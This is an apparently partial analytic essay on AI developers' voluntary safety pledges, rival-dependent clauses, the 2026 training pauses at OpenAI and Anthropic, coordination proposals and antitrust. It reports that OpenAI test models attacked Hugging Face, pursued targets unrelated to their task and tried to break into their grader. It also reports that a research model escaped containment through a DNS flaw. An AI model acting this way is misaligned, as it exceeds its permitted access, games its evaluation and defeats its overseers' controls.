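Governments had also done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped, because they were prioritising competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND thinks that security strong enough to stop the best state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

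Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker precautions, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". This is the displacement argument applied to research. It is stronger here than for cigarettes in one respect, because safety researchers need capable models to study, whereas CVS didn't need to sell tobacco to know how to help smokers quit. But a developer's own training can cause the disaster it fears, so stopping removes some danger even if rivals continue.

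The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but is not bound to meet them. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review the report in some cases.

In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is ahead of them and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model supports a pause by the leader. But three equally advanced companies could all avoid delaying under such a clause, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead.

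### What people who relied on the promise lost

A promise to pause matters only when pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is greatest when competitors are close behind. Anthropic already had strong competitors in September 2023. Critics can fairly say that if rivals' progress is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it never covered the situation people wanted it for.

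They can make a similar point about the ambiguous tests. A cautious policy would have a developer hold back until it can tell whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic followed that logic at level 3, where it put the safeguards in place without being sure its models needed them. At the higher levels, where the same caution might have meant stopping, Anthropic used the uncertainty as part of its case for a new policy.

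People had also made decisions because of the promise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who came for the promise to pause turned down other work and helped to build the models. Some lawmakers may have thought stricter rules less urgent because a leading company had already bound itself. Voluntary action can replace a law in this way. Neither group can recover the years it spent relying on the promise, though nobody has counted how many recruits or votes it influenced.

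A promise can slow a race only if rivals believe it. A company that has withdrawn one pledge will find it harder to convince OpenAI, or a Chinese developer, that it would keep the next. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic replies that the policy was always subject to revision and that the company announced the change openly, before reaching the higher levels. It could instead have kept the old wording and defined those levels so loosely that they required nothing, but it says that would have undermined the policy's spirit. This is a good answer to accusations of deceit, but a weaker one to people who relied on the promise, because Anthropic could have relaxed the security standard that RAND thinks impossible and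 still promised to pause for other dangers.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Developers had been making their pledges depend on one another for some time before this.

| Date | Developer | What it said about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
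| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It will delay if it is ahead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

Anthropic justified its 2024 clause on the grounds that its own models would add only a small risk if someone else were already creating a serious one. But if five developers each reason this way, the risks they add could together exceed the original one, just as the bandits in Glover's example empty the villagers' bowls by each taking a single bean from every bowl.

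OpenAI's clause is the best known and has four conditions. Before changing its safeguards, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had actually changed, acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting them, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards at 40, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 41. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and once a worse system is on sale, the risk added by almost any other system can look small.

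The clause could reduce total harm if customers have already moved to the dangerous system, because a product that is less strict than before but still safer than the rival's could win some of them back. This is the break-even calculation in reverse, and it works only if the customers OpenAI gains come mostly from the less safe seller.

### Whether there was a race to the top

Anthropic hopes to cause what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which careful practices at one company push others to match them. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

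Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its policy, and that some companies built classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish such policies.

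As with CVS and the pharmacy bans, though, the same campaign may have prompted both Anthropic's policy and those that followed. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic develop the idea and was urging other developers to take it up. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have written a similar policy that winter without Anthropic's example, though perhaps a less detailed one.

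After developers had adopted voluntary safety policies, California (SB 53, September 2025) and New York (the RAISE Act, December 2025) enacted laws that require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice asks for similar plans. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped to inform these rules, which is likely given how closely they resemble each other. California's law also makes developers follow the plans they publish, which gives a voluntary plan some legal force but also gives a careful company a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

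Competitors copied the written framework, the testing and some of the filters. OpenAI's first framework also included a commitment similar to Anthropic's promise to pause. It ruled out further work on any model that remained at the highest of four risk levels after safeguards. But OpenAI has since allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival is careless, and Anthropic has dropped its own promise. Meta refused to sign the European code.

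Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but has a deeper objection to the strategy. Anthropic has to stay near the front to make its rivals more careful, which also speeds up the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of careful isn't nearly good enough for the added care to outweigh the harm from that speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

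### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), many copies of the model worked together, went after targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Cailian Press's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the attack and the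 evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Some of the work had restarted, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and thought the pause would affect later ones.

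The new monitoring will be a greater burden than the two-week pause if OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of any suspicious activity, and estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

This pause is the best evidence for pledges. OpenAI acted partly because a model seemed to have reached a threshold that the company had set in advance, in a framework that Anthropic says its own policy encouraged. But the attack on Hugging Face had just embarrassed OpenAI, which might have stopped to repair its security even without a framework, so the pause doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI is more careful than its competitors.

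OpenAI began a second halt six weeks after the first, suspending training of its most advanced models after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model had found a flaw in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used the flaw to reach outside services. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026)).

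Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. A competitor that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting after OpenAI had resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay in disclosure makes mutual restraint harder.

### Anthropic delays its next model

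On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) explains as making AI behave in line with human values and intent. Amodei said no security incident or suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

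Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work, according to a reader's summary of the essay, posted below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

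| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Training of the most advanced models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | A model reached the internet without permission | No incident, according to Amodei |
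| Other changes | Monitoring that needs about 20% extra computing power | No internet access during training | 14-day wait before using new models for capability research |

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He proposes a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

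Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promised 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. The actual delay would be at most 84 days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The shorter wait may still be useful as a trial. If two weeks prove easy to observe and hard to get around, lawmakers will have less reason to think that 60 days couldn't work.

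A commenter below StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic's six-week delay is real, or whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Sceptics had raised a similar doubt about OpenAI in August. Liu quotes people who suspected that a "safety" pause could hide a training run that was going badly, and outsiders could not tell such a pause from a genuine one. Another commenter answers that an employee would probably expose a fake pause now that Amodei has described it so publicly.

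Outside inspectors could settle the question. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists with much the same access as employees. A statement from them about what the company's computers were doing between November and January would be far stronger evidence than either side's guess.

Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and because he believes safe AI is possible. A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this view with hypothetical numbers. If AI goes well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% of the time when someone else does, the chance of disaster is 20% with Anthropic and 40% with a rival. Stopping would then increase the danger if a rival were more than 50% likely to build the same AI anyway.

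The numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that only the company that gets there first creates any risk. Almost any developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest could use them to justify continuing. But they show why someone might refuse to stop and still accept a six-week delay, as long as the delay is too short to change who gets there first.

### How competitors, customers and investors reacted

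*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage to competitors. Lotz's account doesn't mention Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. If those developers kept to their schedules, they gained up to six weeks on Anthropic.

In the essay, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead over China, and about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The actual loss could be smaller. OpenAI had just lost several weeks too, so Anthropic may have fallen behind its closest competitor by only a few days or weeks. Chinese developers have also trained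 models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, so a delay at a leading American developer could slow them as well.

The Hugging Face attack probably influenced both companies, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example. In September Amodei had written that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. The Parkland shooting similarly prompted the age limits at both Dick's and Walmart.

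Investors took Anthropic's news calmly. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day. The shares were already volatile, having fallen below the flotation price of $83 the week before, so one morning's rise doesn't show that shareholders like pauses. In August, some OpenAI investors were disappointed that its quarterly revenue had grown only 18%, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion. The pause can't have caused that slow growth, because the quarter ended in June.

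Customers have had little to react to, because a delay in pretraining takes nothing off the market and they will notice it only when the next model arrives later than it would have. The pause in general releases could affect them sooner. By 5 December, only five days had passed since Anthropic's announcement and about four months since OpenAI's first halt. That is too short to show a lasting loss of market share, so it is premature to claim that restraint has or hasn't handed the market to rivals in these cases. Better evidence will come from where business customers renew their contracts in 2027 and whether Anthropic's next model appears behind its competitors'.

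### Proposals to slow everyone down

Both companies now say they want to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei argued for pacing, which means slowing AI capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. But since about summer 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of models might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

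His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer lets in embedded evaluators, as some banks let in resident supervisors. Developers in democratic countries then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while keeping export controls on China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for other developers.

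The November essay turns this into principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let evaluators work inside their companies. They would also have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

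On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei's waiting period, which limits how quickly AI improves rather than how capable it may become, would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector can count the days since a model finished training. Measuring how much more intelligent a model is than a person is far harder, and Anthropic had already found narrower thresholds, such as help with biological weapons, too ambiguous to rely on.

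The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for audits of frontier developers but sets no speed limit, so a developer could pass every audit and still train as fast as its computers allowed. Audits would still help with a later speed limit, because companies are more likely to slow down if they trust that someone would notice a rival speeding up. Amodei welcomes the accord because it advocates steps like the embedded evaluators throughout the industry. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

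Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks all this falls well short in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was done. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. This is close to Irving's idea of a pause that ends if nobody joins, but applied to countries instead of companies.

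### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law treats a pause that one company chooses alone very differently from one that companies agree on together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that isn't trying to monopolise a market can delay its own product for any reason, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay. If Google had then seen the announcement and independently decided to wait, that would normally have been lawful too.

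If the two had agreed to wait, they would have been competitors agreeing to limit output. Courts weigh the benefits of some such agreements to competition against the damage, but safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that the society couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI developer that defended an agreement not to race by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

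Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to develop a technology more slowly, because such agreements can harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment, and the companies settled the case.

Offering to pause if competitors do carries more legal risk than pausing unilaterally, but less than agreeing with competitors to pause. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal how it would price if its only rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even without an agreement. Regulators might well be more lenient about a conditional pause, since it doesn't concern prices. In theory, a conditional offer is also more likely than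 a unilateral pause to slow a race.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can lobby together for a law without breaching antitrust rules, and they can all obey a limit that Congress sets on the speed of AI development. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, as it did for medical suppliers during the pandemic. Such an agreement gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The defence department had considered using the same act against Anthropic in February.

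### Rules that suit the leading companies

Leading developers that ask for regulation can be suspected of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei mentions that critics accuse Anthropic of this. If testing, security and embedded evaluators cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reached by the time it first filed to sell shares, but it would bankrupt most start-ups. A rule that held back every frontier model could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Critics can quote Amodei's September essay, which recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

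Self-interest doesn't settle whether a rule would reduce harm, though. DuPont wanted limits on CFCs so that its substitutes would sell, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Whom a rule restrains matters more. California's law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups most of the compliance burden. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader and let others catch up, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to support one. The charge of self-interest fits export controls better, because they weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost the company little, although Amodei defends them on security grounds.

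Amodei also opposes two protections that a company trying to shield itself would want. He argues that complying with a federal AI law shouldn't protect developers from lawsuits over harm they cause, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the rest of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees on both points. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for the government to be able to block or deter releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while warning against overly broad powers. As long as Anthropic is among the leading developers, its models would be among the first the government could block.
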